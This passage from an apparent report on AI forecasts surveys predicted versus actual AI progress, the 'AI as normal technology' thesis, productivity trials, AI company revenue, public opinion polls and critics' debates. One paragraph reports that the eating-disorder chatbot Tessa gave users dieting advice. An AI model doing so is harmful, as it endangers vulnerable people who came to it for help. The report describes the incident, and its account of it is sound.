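| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film: close | Make a film fit for a festival: not done |
| Designing games | Make a simple two-hour story game: probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour one: not done |
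| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 olympiad: done | Write a paper for a top journal: done "in spirit" |

The last verdict is doubtful. AI systems had settled more than a dozen open questions in mathematics, and proof-checking programs had confirmed the results, but several people told Cotra that the systems couldn't explain their work well enough to write the paper themselves.

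If her probabilities were right, AI should do about five of the ten tasks in the year (5 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.2 = 5), or about three by mid-August at a steady pace. By then it had done two for certain, and four if the story game and the paper count. Four would roughly fit her estimate that milestones were arriving 30 to 50 per cent faster than she had predicted. But ten tasks are a small sample, and she relied heavily on two AI models to help score them. She also points out that she chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and that AI systems do disproportionately well at such tasks.

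Her record by field is more informative than the total. AI was clearly ahead of her forecast in mathematics and a little ahead in playing and designing games. It was about where she had expected in video and logistics.

### How dates for AGI have moved

Most predicted dates for AGI moved sharply closer in 2023. The median date AI researchers gave for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 in a 2022 survey to 2047 in a similar survey in 2023. Their date for full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. Forecasters on Metaculus also brought forward their date for the first general AI system, to the early 2030s. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the two surveys and evidently surprised many researchers.

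In 2025 the Metaculus date slipped by about two years, and one *AI 2027* author postponed his forecast. Progress in 2026 then persuaded some people, including François Chollet, to make their dates earlier again. Cotra was more cautious, and did not think that easier milestones arriving early should automatically make her expect the most extreme ones sooner.

Forecasters should change their dates when they learn something, and a date should usually slip a little if a year passes without news, as it does for the person who always says "twenty years". A postponed date therefore doesn't prove that the forecaster was never serious, although sceptics sometimes treat it as proof. A forecaster is making a mistake if she can predict which way her next revision will go. For example, a researcher who expects fast progress to surprise her again should bring her date forward now.

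A thirteen-year change in a single year also shows that the original date had little basis. The estimate is too unstable to support plans that depend on 2047 rather than 2040 or 2060.

### Digital tasks and physical ones

These cases suggest that people expect too little from AI on digital tasks with clear right answers, as in the olympiad, Cybench and Cotra's mathematics forecasts. They also suggest that people expect too much when AI must work in the physical world or needs a regulator's permission, as in the executives' forecasts about driverless cars and Hinton's about radiologists.

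One plausible reason for the difference is that a program can attempt a million mathematics problems overnight and find out at once which answers are right, while a car company has to wait for rare events such as a burst water main or a funeral procession. A driving error may also kill someone, and a state can take the cars off the freeway in an afternoon. Hospitals have similar worries about missing a tumour.

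But different kinds of people made these forecasts, so the pattern might reflect who was forecasting rather than what they were forecasting. The executives who promised driverless taxis had cars to sell, while the superforecasters who doubted that AI would win gold had no commercial stake. It is better to compare forecasts that the same people made in both areas. The participants in the 2022 tournament were too pessimistic about AI benchmarks and too optimistic about climate machinery, which supports the hypothesis. Cotra's forecasts support only the first half, because she was too pessimistic about mathematics but about right on logistics.

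Some cases don't fit the hypothesis. Chess is a fully specified task, yet Simon's ten-year forecast for it was thirty years too early. The 2025 forecasters overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified. Brooks was too pessimistic about Tesla's car without a steering wheel and, at least if remote help is allowed, about driverless taxis that pick up passengers anywhere. The hypothesis therefore describes a tendency since about 2020, when computing power and training data became plentiful, and it applies best to forecasts by people with no product to sell.

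Revenue doesn't fit neatly either, because it measures real-world use of AI, yet it was twice what forecasters expected. Epoch AI offers it as a possible counterexample to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's view that models become impressive as fast as optimists predict but useful only as fast as sceptics predict. One explanation is that companies sell LLMs over the internet, and in most jobs customers can use them without anyone's permission. If so, physical work and regulation slow AI down more than the step from doing well on tests to attracting paying customers does.

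Two more forecasts can be checked at the end of 2027. Brooks says that driverless taxis will not reach 50 of the biggest American cities before 2028, even with remote help. Musk told Tesla's shareholders that he was 99 per cent confident that its cars would drive without supervision everywhere on Earth in 2027. Ehsan (2026) reports in *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere* that Musk became much more cautious minutes later, when a shareholder asked about owning a Cybercab.

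## The argument that capable AI will still change the economy slowly

Even after driverless taxis could handle most journeys, they still had to satisfy regulators and cope with rare hazards. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect similar obstacles to slow AI in most of the economy. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, they predicted that AI would transform the economy and society over decades rather than years.

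They compare AI to electricity and the internet, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary* (2026), the political scientist Yascha Mounk objected that anything on the scale of electricity sounds rather abnormal, and Narayanan agreed that people should take AI seriously. He denies being an AI sceptic, but in this report's terms he is an impact sceptic, though only about the speed of change.

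### From a new model to a changed workplace

Narayanan and Kapoor separate the invention of a method, such as the LLM, from the development of products that use it. People then have to adopt the products, and firms, professions and laws have to adapt to them. Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, give an example from programming. The LLM came first, then code editors that use it, and then individuals began making simple apps with those editors. Software tailored to each user would come last.

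Safety limits how quickly AI is adopted where mistakes are dangerous. The essay's example is a program from the health-software company Epic that was meant to warn doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and raised many false alarms. Hospitals have to check for such problems before they rely on a program, even if it scores better on benchmarks.

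Organisations can be slow to adopt even old, proven technology. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, point out that air traffic control still runs on mid-20th-century technology, despite the obvious drawbacks. They also find that AI often speeds up a part of the work that wasn't holding it up. If the lawyers on both sides of a dispute can draft documents faster, for example, each side may just draft more of them.

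Having access to AI is also different from using it. The original essay cites a survey from August 2024 in which 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but so infrequently that it assisted only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours, or 12 to 84 minutes in a 40-hour week. The guide adds that almost a year after ChatGPT offered reasoning models, fewer than 1 per cent of its users used one on any given day. But use of reasoning rose dramatically when GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. Some barriers to adoption are therefore product faults that a company can fix quickly.

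Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the economy slowly even if its capabilities keep advancing rapidly. Interest in their essay surged after the disappointing launch of GPT-5, but they warned that anyone the launch had won over might have misunderstood their argument.

But Narayanan and Kapoor did keep some claims about capability. They think "superintelligence", as people usually describe it, is incoherent, and that machines will far surpass people at relatively few real-world tasks. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. Scott Alexander, whose image bet featured earlier, objected that evolution had no reason to make people as good as possible at forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that human intelligence is special because of people's mastery of tools,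 including AI, and not because of their biology, so better AI will often improve human performance too. This is a reasonable view of people, but it makes the prediction harder to test, because the more AI a team of forecasters is allowed to use, the less its score shows about what the people contribute.

### Electric motors in factories built for steam

Their main historical comparison is with the electrification of factories, which the economic historian Paul David described in a 1990 paper. As *On the Dynamo and Email* recounts, a typical factory in 1900 had one huge steam engine that turned overhead shafts, and belts and pulleys carried the power to machines packed closely around them. Many owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the rest. Electricity's great advantage was that each machine could have its own small motor, so owners could arrange machines in the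 order of the work. But that meant redesigning the building and the jobs in it, and few owners would scrap a working factory to do so.

Commercial power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share took about two more decades to reach half, and the large gains in productivity came in the 1920s. *new technologies take time to reach the productivity stats* concludes from this that a delay of decades does not show that a technology is overhyped. According to the IMF (2025), the historian Nicholas Crafts found that the gains from steam also came late, only after 1830, some sixty years after James Watt patented his improved engine.

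These cases show that a powerful technology can change the economy slowly, but not that AI will. Firms can rent an LLM over the internet without rebuilding anything, and unlike an electric motor, it can advise them on how to reorganise. *Is AI as Normal Technology a Misnomer* adds that when machines replaced muscle, people could move to work that used their brains, but it isn't clear what they would move to if machines replaced those too. This objection depends on AI becoming good enough to substitute for people in most jobs, including reorganising a company. If it does, the comparison with electricity will be much less useful.

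Narayanan and Kapoor call the core of the theory "almost tautological", since it says only that a long causal chain connects AI capabilities with their effects, and that people can intervene along the way. Someone could accept this and still expect the chain to take five years. Narayanan and Kapoor differ from their opponents in claiming that it will take decades.

### Layoffs, hiring and the software industry

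In *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* (June 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor applied the theory to software engineering, which they chose because AI was most capable there and few regulations restricted its use. They examined well-known layoffs that the press or the companies had attributed to AI. Block, a payments company, cut 4,000 jobs in February, and its founder attributed the cuts to AI. But Block had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under financial pressure. Snap also attributed about 1,000 job cuts to AI, but they followed an investor's campaign for lower costs. Reporters linked 3,000 cuts at Intuit to AI, but its chief executive said that AI had nothing to do with them.

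Since March 2025, New York has asked companies that announce mass layoffs to tick a box if AI was a cause. By late May 2026 only one company had done so, and it accounted for 46 of the roughly 25,000 workers covered by the announcements, or about 0.2 per cent. Companies may have reasons to exaggerate AI's role to investors and play it down to state officials, so neither their press releases nor their forms are conclusive. In a survey of more than 1,000 executives, 21 per cent had made large cuts in anticipation of AI and only 2 per cent because of AI they had put to use, which fits the view that many cuts were based on what companies expected AI to do.

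Narayanan and Kapoor also cite research finding that AI reduces employment mainly by slowing hiring. If that is right, the fact that few layoffs have really been caused by AI is good evidence against claims of mass layoffs but weak evidence that programmers' jobs are safe.

Their explanation for the lack of layoffs is that software work consists of deciding what to make, making it, and delivering it. AI speeds up the second part. Suppose that writing code takes 40 per cent of an engineer's time and AI makes it ten times as fast. The whole job then takes 60 + 4 = 64 per cent as long as before, so she can do about 1.6 times as much work. Even if AI wrote code instantly, she could do only about 1.7 times as much.

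The arithmetic holds only if the other 60 per cent doesn't change. A more capable system might also interview customers, choose features and test the result. Narayanan and Kapoor say that better capabilities alone won't overcome the resistance in those parts of the job. They may be right where a customer or a court wants a person to be responsible, but that isn't true of everything an engineer does besides writing code.

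The theory is most vulnerable to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. According to the main text of the 2025 guide, the argument would survive self-improving AI, but a footnote said it was more likely to be wrong in that case. By July 2026 the exception was part of the main claim. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote at a machine-learning conference in Seoul, Narayanan defended the theory "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gave recursive self-improvement as an example. He still denied that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. *At a glance*, a list of the authors' essays, includes one from August which reports, from two case studies, that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research.

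### Faster code, slower software

The best experiments on productivity have also been on programmers. In early 2025 METR recruited 16 experienced developers who worked on large open-source projects they knew well. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly decided which ones they could use AI for. With AI, they took 19 per cent longer. They had expected AI to save them 24 per cent of their time, and afterwards they still thought it had saved 20 per cent.

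METR assigned the tasks at random, so the developers could not have skewed the comparison by saving AI for the hardest ones. But 16 people are a small sample, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the extra time they took with AI ran from 2 to 39 per cent. The developers also had less to gain from AI than newcomers to the same code, and they used models that are now well out of date. The finding of most lasting importance is that they couldn't tell AI had slowed them down. If skilled people can make that mistake, surveys that ask workers how much time AI saves them are poor evidence.

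METR began a larger trial later in 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Developers from the first trial took about 18 per cent less time with AI, and new recruits about 4 per cent less, though both confidence intervals included zero effect. Between 30 and 50 per cent of developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. AI would probably have helped a lot on these tasks, so METR thought the true speed-up was larger and decided to change its method. The 19 per cent slowdown in the first trial therefore doesn't fairly describe AI coding tools in 2026.

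A developer who finishes tasks sooner may not produce more software that people want. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and that downloads did not rise to match. MIT Sloan reported their results in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

This is what Narayanan and Kapoor would predict if writing code was never the main bottleneck, but there are other possible explanations. Some of the extra code may belong to unfinished projects. Downloads also depend on how much time users have, which doesn't increase when programmers work faster. And some people may use AI to write small programs for themselves, which benefits them without producing a release.

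The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI launched in October 2025, measures how often AI can do a whole job alone. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, such as architectural drawings, animations and video games. Human judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work in place of the freelancer's. The best agent at the launch succeeded on six projects, or 2.5 per cent.

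That was a useful corrective to benchmark scores, because a client can't use a building plan that is 90 per cent right. But it measures whether an agent can replace a person, so an agent that did nine tenths of a project and left someone an hour of corrections would score nothing, even though it might save a firm a lot of money. The launch score also predates every AI model released in 2026.

### How many firms use AI

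The share of American firms that use AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to US Census Bureau survey figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026. At that pace, half of firms would use it by about 2031. That would be faster than the electrification of factories, but the two measures differ. The bureau counts a shop that uses a chatbot for its advertisements as a user, while David measured how much of the machinery ran on electricity. A count of firms also gives a corner shop the same weight as Walmart, so it doesn't show what share of the economy's work involves AI.

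Larger firms are further ahead. The consultancy McKinsey reported in *The state of AI in 2026* that 40 per cent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. But fewer than two in five companies reported any effect on operating profit, a share little changed from the previous year. This gap between use and profit is consistent with slow diffusion, but it would also appear if AI made every company in an industry more efficient and competition forced them to pass the savings on to customers. McKinsey sells advice on AI, and its figures come from what managers told it.

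### Revenue and the burden of proof

Stefan Schubert thinks that such evidence no longer justifies caution about AI. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* (Schubert 2026) addresses people who distrust speculation and want forecasts to rest on clear trends. Schubert grants that their caution used to be reasonable. In 2020 the best-known model of AI timelines, by Ajeya Cotra, compared the computing power used in training with estimates for the human brain, and its dates moved by decades depending on the biological process used for comparison. Forecasters now have direct measurements, such as METR's task horizons, and above all revenue. If revenue keeps growing at anything like its recent rate, AI will be a large part of the economy within a decade. Schubert concludes that the burden of proof is on those who expect a sharp slowdown.

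Revenue has an advantage over benchmarks because it reflects whether customers think a product is worth paying for. Since most business customers pay according to how much they use, revenue also addresses Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that statistics on access don't show how much people use AI.

Yarrow Bouchard, replying to Schubert on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that the revenue fits other explanations equally well. AI might be a set of narrow but profitable tools that will never lead to AGI, or it might be in an investment bubble. A trend predicts little unless we know what causes it. An accelerating car, for example, will never exceed the speed of light, and a joke chart in *The Economist* once extrapolated the number of blades on a razor to fourteen. Whether revenue keeps growing depends on what AI becomes able to do, which is the question in dispute.

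Bouchard is right that a revenue chart can't show that AGI is near. But if narrow tools took over a tenth of the world's economic activity, that would refute the view that AI will change the economy slowly, whether or not anyone called them AGI. As Schubert says, a bubble explains share prices better than sales, although it can inflate sales too if the customers are start-ups spending investors' money. Bouchard's comparison with the stock market is weaker. Past share prices are a poor guide to future ones because traders have already acted on the information in them, but nothing similar stops a company's sales from growing steadily for years.

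The exchange took place in May 2026, so it can be checked against later figures. A commenter called JoshYou had pointed out that Anthropic's revenue tripled in one quarter, a pace that would multiply it by 81 in a year. He said it would be stupid to expect that to last, but he thought growth of at least tenfold a year might continue for a while. He put annualised revenue at nearly $45 billion in early May. In August, Reuters cited a source who said it had passed $65 billion by the end of July. If both figures are right, revenue grew by about 44 per cent in twelve weeks, or roughly fivefold a year. That is much slower than the earlier pace, which fits Bouchard's argument, but still far faster than is normal for a company of that size.

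OpenAI's figures are less certain. Reports in mid-August put its annualised revenue above $40 billion, and on 29 September Axios, citing unnamed sources, put it near $70 billion. A rise of up to 75 per cent in under seven weeks is possible, but the two figures may measure different things. Annualised revenue is usually a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve, so neither company has earned these sums in a year. Another of Schubert's readers noted that the companies also calculate it differently.

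Based on these reports, the two companies' combined sales are about $105 billion to $135 billion a year, or roughly a tenth of 1 per cent of world output, which is about $120 trillion. To reach a tenth of today's world output, their sales would have to grow a hundredfold. Doing so in ten years would require growth of about 58 per cent a year. Growth could therefore slow a great deal from its 2026 rate and still meet Schubert's forecast, but it would have to last much longer than it has so far.

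### Why economists expect modest growth

Economists mostly expect AI to change the economy slowly. In a survey Schubert describes, the Forecasting Research Institute asked them to imagine that by 2030 AI would outperform the best people in research, coding and leadership, and handle nearly all physical tasks. Even then, they expected the American economy to grow by only 3.5 per cent a year by 2050. They expected 55 per cent of adults to be working or looking for work, down from 61 per cent.

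Schubert suspects that they did not fully take in the scenario and had thought little about AI and growth. Zvi Mowshowitz similarly says in *The Three AI Pills* that most economists underestimate even the AI that already exists. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told economists and bankers at the IMF's October 2026 meeting to expect "significant, rapid change" (Clark 2026, *Import AI 477*). He has a commercial interest in that view, though that doesn't make it wrong.

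The forecasts are also less modest than they sound. One of Schubert's readers, Kevin Kuruc, guessed that without AI the economy would grow by about 1.75 per cent a year in 2050, because the population is ageing and new ideas are getting harder to find. Output would double in 40 years at that rate, but in 20 years at 3.5 per cent. Kuruc also thought the institute had chosen economists who work on AI. Another reader, Jacob Peacock, noted that the share of adults in the labour force has stayed between 58 and 67 per cent since the 1940s. A fall from 61 to 55 per cent would remove about one worker in ten.

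Growth also depends on what kind of invention AI is. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) compares it with three earlier ones. The light bulb raised output per hour once, and its effect on growth faded when everyone had one. If AI is like that and makes workers 10 per cent more productive over ten years, it will add about one percentage point to annual growth during that decade and nothing afterwards. The dynamo had longer-lasting effects because it kept improving and led to many other inventions. The microscope made research itself more productive. The paper finds that generative AI has features of both the dynamo and the microscope, which is a reason to expect lasting effects, but they could still take a long time to arrive.

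### Results that would favour each side

Thompson (2026) observed in May, in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, that American growth was average and unemployment was below 5 per cent, three and a half years after ChatGPT came out. These figures fit Narayanan and Kapoor's theory, but they also fit the view, held by most people who expect rapid change, that it will begin once AI is more capable.

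Narayanan and Kapoor decline to predict what the world will look like in 2035 or 2045, because they think that depends on choices people have not yet made. Asked about 2027, they said the world would look "pretty much like the world in 2025". Later results could show more clearly which side is right.

| Date | Result | What it would favour |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2028 | OpenAI and Anthropic have combined annualised revenue above $340 billion | Schubert, because revenue would be on course for a tenth of today's world output by 2036 |
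| End of 2028 | Their combined revenue is below $200 billion | Bouchard, because the trend would have broken |
| End of 2030 | The American economy has grown by at least 3.5 per cent a year for three years, without a recession just before | Rapid change, about twenty years ahead of the economists' forecast |
| End of 2030 | AI can complete most of the Remote Labor Index alone, but growth is still about 2 per cent | Narayanan and Kapoor |
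| End of 2030 | AI still fails most of those projects, and growth is about 2 per cent | Doubts about what AI can do |

The last two rows have the same growth rate but different meanings. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that the economy will change slowly even if AI becomes very capable, so slow growth supports their claim only if AI has become very capable.

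## How public argument moved from whether AI works to what it does

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI is useful and argue about how quickly it will change the economy. According to a popular account, the wider public used to doubt that AI could do much and now worries about what it will do to them. The ideal test would be a poll asking the same question about AI's abilities every year since 2022, but no large pollster seems to have run one. Pollsters have mostly asked people how they feel about AI, whether they use it and what they expect it to do to jobs.

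### Repeated questions in opinion polls

Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) contains the longest useful series. Since December 2022, Pew has asked American adults whether the growing role of AI in everyday life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. A 2021 version of the question was worded differently. Pew's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) repeats a question about regulation, and NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) repeats one about use. Gallup (2026) and Quinnipiac University (2026) have repeated questions about harm.

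| Answer from American adults | Pollster | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | Pew Research Center | 38% (December 2022), 52% (August 2023) | 52% (June 2026) |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years | Pew Research Center | 64% (August 2024) | 71% (June 2026) |
| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI | Pew Research Center | 62% (2024) | 67% (February 2026) |
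| AI does more harm than good | Gallup | 40% (2023), 31% (2025) | 39% (2026) |
| AI will do more harm than good in my daily life | Quinnipiac University | 44% (April 2025) | 55% (March 2026) |
| AI's information is trustworthy most or almost all of the time | Quinnipiac University | 22% (April 2025) | 21% (March 2026) |
| Never use AI for personal activities | NORC | 51% (April 2025) | 38% (November 2025) |

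The first row comes from a survey of 3,488 people in its latest round, with a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points. Concern rose by 14 points in the months after ChatGPT came out and has stayed between 50 and 52 per cent since, although the models have improved enormously. But Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) shows that between 2023 and 2026 concern rose from 42 to 55 per cent among adults under 30 and fell from 59 to 47 per cent among those aged 50 to 64.

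A person may worry about AI because she thinks it works badly, for example if her insurance company's chatbot makes things up. Answers about jobs are better evidence of whether people think AI works, since someone who expects it to reduce employment must think that it can do some of the work, or at least that employers will believe it can. In 2026, 10 per cent of Americans told Pew that AI would make little difference to the number of jobs, down from 14 per cent in 2024. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports a similar result from Gallup's survey, in which nearly eight in ten expected fewer jobs within a decade.

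Doubt about regulation probably has more to do with who is president. Between 2024 and 2026, when Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden, the share with little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI rose from 54 to 74 per cent among Democrats and fell from 70 to 61 per cent among Republicans. Americans who want more regulation seem to outnumber those who want less. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites a survey in which 41 per cent thought federal rules would not go far enough and 27 per cent thought they would go too far. The report also describes a yearly international Ipsos poll that began in 2022, but the poll's global averages are hard to compare because the list of countries has changed.

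Fear of harm has not risen steadily on every measure. Gallup's figure fell by nine points and then rose by eight. In January 2026, 26 per cent of the 1,133 people in YouGov's *Acceptability of AI Uses* (2026) expected AI to have positive effects on society, and YouGov (2026) found 31 per cent in April. Different questions can also reverse the balance between optimists and pessimists. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found twice as many people expecting a negative impact on the United States as a positive one, but Planned Obsolescence cites a 2025 poll by David Shor in which optimists outnumbered pessimists by about four points.

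Quinnipiac's question about how often people can trust information that AI generates is the nearest thing to a repeated question about ability. The answers barely changed in a year, with the share who said "hardly ever" rising from 24 to 27 per cent. Yet HotHardware's *Majority Of Americans Say AI Does More Harm Than Good, Poll Finds*, which describes the same survey of 1,397 adults, reports that the share who had used AI for research rose from 37 per cent to more than half. In Pew's February survey of 5,119 adults, 30 per cent thought chatbots helped their productivity and 5 per cent thought they hurt it. About half of adults used chatbots, so roughly six in ten users found them helpful.

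Many Americans distrust AI's answers, use it anyway and expect it to destroy jobs. People can sensibly use a tool they don't trust, because they may be able to check its answers or may not mind a few mistakes. The polls therefore give little support to the idea that fear of AI has replaced doubt about it.

### Weizenbaum and the computer therapist

Criticism of AI's effects is also much older than capable AI. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist. It looked for keywords and patterns in what a user typed, swapped pronouns such as "my" and "your", and put the result into a stock phrase. If a user mentioned her mother, it might ask her to say more about her family. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on the program for months and knew what it was, but after a few exchanges she asked him to leave the room. Some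 psychiatrists proposed using such programs in hospitals short of therapists, and predicted that one computer could handle several hundred patients an hour.

These reactions alarmed Weizenbaum, and in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he argued that there are things computers should not do, whether or not they can. His examples included treating psychiatric patients and judging court cases. "We ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom," he wrote. John McCarthy, an organiser of the Dartmouth conference, had asked what judges know that we cannot tell a computer. Weizenbaum thought this was the wrong question. He set no limit on how intelligent a computer might become, but he thought its intelligence would always be alien to human concerns, because it would not have lived a human life.

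ELIZA shows how a program can do harm without being capable. A lonely patient who believes that a program understands her may confide in it instead of in someone who could help. But Weizenbaum's argument about judges applies even if computers would do the job well, which makes it harder to accept. If a program sentenced people more consistently than judges do and made fewer errors, keeping it out of the courts would mean that some people spent longer in prison than they deserved. Weizenbaum would have to say that this was worth it, or that a sentence is legitimate only if a person takes responsibility for it.

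### Whether a useless tool can take jobs

Emily Bender and Alex Hanna's book *The AI Con* (2025) combines both kinds of criticism. They describe "AI" as a marketing term for many different kinds of automation, and chatbots as machines that produce plausible text without understanding it. They also accuse companies of taking artists' work, exploiting the low-paid people who label data, and using automation as an excuse to cut staff. They expect AI to make many people's jobs worse, but not to replace most workers.

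A technology can threaten people's livelihoods even if it is useless. A publisher who replaces a translator with a program that can't do any of her work will eventually have to rehire her or go out of business. But it takes time to find out that a program doesn't work, and the person who buys it often isn't the person who has to put up with the results. In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, decided to close its helpline soon after the staff had voted to form a union, and they lost their jobs. The charity planned to keep offering a chatbot called Tessa, which was no substitute for them, but took it down that May when users complained that it was giving them dieting advice.

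Mediocre programs can do more lasting damage. Suppose a clerk costs a company $40,000 a year, and a program that does her work slightly worse costs $38,000. The company saves $2,000, and the clerk loses her whole salary until she finds another job. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call such inventions "so-so technologies", because they are good enough to replace workers but not to make society much richer. *The world needs a pro-human AI agenda*, a December 2024 column in Mint, predicts that AI will replace only about 5 per cent of what people do over the next decade, but warns that firms will feel pressure to automate before they know how AI can help them. The executives who told pollsters that they had cut staff in anticipation of AI may have done just that.

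This only partly reconciles the two criticisms. If a country produces the same amount with half as many workers, its output per worker doubles. If AI permanently put half the workforce out of work, productivity would stay the same only if the country also produced half as much. A critic who predicts permanent mass unemployment must therefore also expect either very capable AI or an economic collapse.

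The Korea Times' *From AI boom to economic bust* (2026) comes close to this difficulty. It calls forecasts of very rapid growth an illusion, because AI will do little for productivity in sectors such as care, construction and hospitality. Even if AI doubled productivity in manufacturing, law and banking, which make up about a fifth of the American economy, total output would rise by only 20 per cent. But the column also says that up to half of American and British jobs are vulnerable to automation. Both claims can be true if most of the vulnerable jobs survive, or if bankers who lose theirs become carers, whose work is harder to speed up. The column also warns that AI could lead to job losses even if it works badly. Companies are spending $2.4 trillion on AI equipment, and if investors decide that this money was wasted, the resulting crash could put even people who have never used a chatbot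 out of work.

### The dispute over "AI denialism"

Other commentators think such critics have let their dislike of AI affect their judgement of what it can do. Yascha Mounk, the political scientist who interviewed Narayanan, made this charge in July 2025 in *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*. He distinguishes three forms of denial: that AI is incompetent, that it is only a "stochastic parrot", and that it will have little effect on the economy. His main example of the attitude is a *New Yorker* essay whose author called AI "frankly gross" and admitted she had never used ChatGPT.

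Mounk is right that someone who has never used a chatbot is badly placed to say that it doesn't work. But he also wrote that AI already rivalled "all but the most gifted humans" in most fields. Three months later, the best agent tested in the Remote Labor Index failed nearly all of the index's freelance projects. It's also odd to call economic scepticism a form of denial, since Mounk himself explains that regulations, professional interests and the need to reorganise firms have slowed AI down. Narayanan and Kapoor say much the same, but he disagrees with them about how long those obstacles will last.

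In February 2026 Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* made a similar complaint about left-wing magazines. It quotes *The Nation*, *The New Republic*, the *New York Review of Books* and *n+1*, which had all described chatbots as machines that merely predict or rearrange words, and the novelist Cory Doctorow, who calls chatbots "spicy autocomplete". It compares such descriptions to the argument that carbon dioxide can't warm the planet because it makes up only 0.04 per cent of the atmosphere. In both cases the description is true and makes the thing sound minor, but it does not show that the effects are small.

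That is a good reply to the word "merely". The comparison with climate change is less fair in another respect, because climate scientists overwhelmingly agree about the cause of global warming, whereas AI researchers disagree about how far current methods will go. *Transformer*'s article also drew criticism, including the essay *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate*.

In *Resistance Isn't Denialism*, Bender (2026) rejects the label used by Louis Rosenberg, an AI executive who had written about "the rise of AI denialism". She also responds to Ethan Mollick, a business professor who wanted critics to try as hard as they could to make AI work before dismissing it. She says that she and Hanna wrote their book to direct attention to harm, and that it isn't her job to test companies' products for them. She sees organising against data centres and advising people on which tools to use as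 ways of taking part in the debate on different terms.

Bender is entitled to focus on harm, and nobody needs to test a chatbot to object that its makers used an artist's work without permission. But whether AI can do a particular job is still a factual question that someone has to test. Bender and Koller once did such tests, giving GPT-2 simple sums.

#### A tool for doctors, or a doctor?

In 2026, the journalist Jesse Singal published an article on AI denialism on the left. Osita Nwanevu, another journalist, objected that Singal had dismissed the question of whether LLMs really think. Singal reproduces their argument in *A Response To Critics Of My AI Article*. Nwanevu said that when people ask whether AI can think, they are also asking whether it is "a tool for doctors or a doctor", an artist's assistant or an artist. The answer affects how many jobs will disappear and which ones. Singal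 replied that what happens inside the machine doesn't matter if it can do the tasks that people are paid for.

Nwanevu has a point if "really thinking" is about how a system arrives at its answers. A program might diagnose 1,000 ordinary patients as well as a doctor would, but that record may not show what it would do with a patient whose symptoms don't fit any familiar pattern. A hospital would need to know that before letting the program see patients without a doctor, and knowing how the program works could help predict it. A program that matches symptoms to diagnoses with no model of how the body works may fail in cases where a doctor would stop and reason.

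But Nwanevu admitted that he had no specific definition of thinking, and on some definitions he would be wrong. If a system handled the strange cases as well as the ordinary ones, a hospital could use it as a doctor even if Searle was right that no program understands anything. Singal also points out that nobody can yet explain in detail how an LLM produces its answers, so the hospital would have to rely mainly on tests, including difficult cases the program had not seen. Singal himself distinguishes being able to do many tasks from being able to do a job, so the two men are closer than their exchange suggests.

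Freddie deBoer, also replying to Singal, asked whether it was denial to point out that LLMs still hallucinate, that Anthropic's chief executive had made predictions that failed, or that small practical problems can delay a new technology for years. None of these is denial, because all of them are compatible with AI being or becoming very capable. He also said that even enthusiasts now admitted the scaling laws had broken down. This is a claim about capability, and it looks doubtful because models have improved since then, though companies have also changed how they train them.

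The technologist Anil Dash, quoted in Willison (2025), said that he agreed with almost every common criticism of AI, but that opponents had done nothing to slow its adoption by competing to express those criticisms in the most scathing way.

### Rodrik's five stages

In *The Five Stages of AI Grief*, published by Social Europe in November 2026, the Harvard economist Dani Rodrik uses the psychiatrist Elisabeth Kübler-Ross's stages of grief to describe how he, as a sceptic, changed his mind about AI. At first he thought of it as a glorified search engine (denial). Then it irritated him by inventing legal cases and writing his students' essays (anger). When it improved, he decided that AI would do the work while people supplied judgement and imagination (bargaining).

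He gave up that view after trying to find the limits of his chatbot. He asked it to advise the president on an imaginary shortage of carers in 2027, and it produced a detailed memo with costs and, without being asked, a political strategy. When he told it to ignore political realities, it suggested creating a national corps of young carers and converting empty offices into care districts. It also turned one of his manuscripts into a comedy routine that made him laugh. He then became depressed at the thought of a world that would need human thinking less and less.

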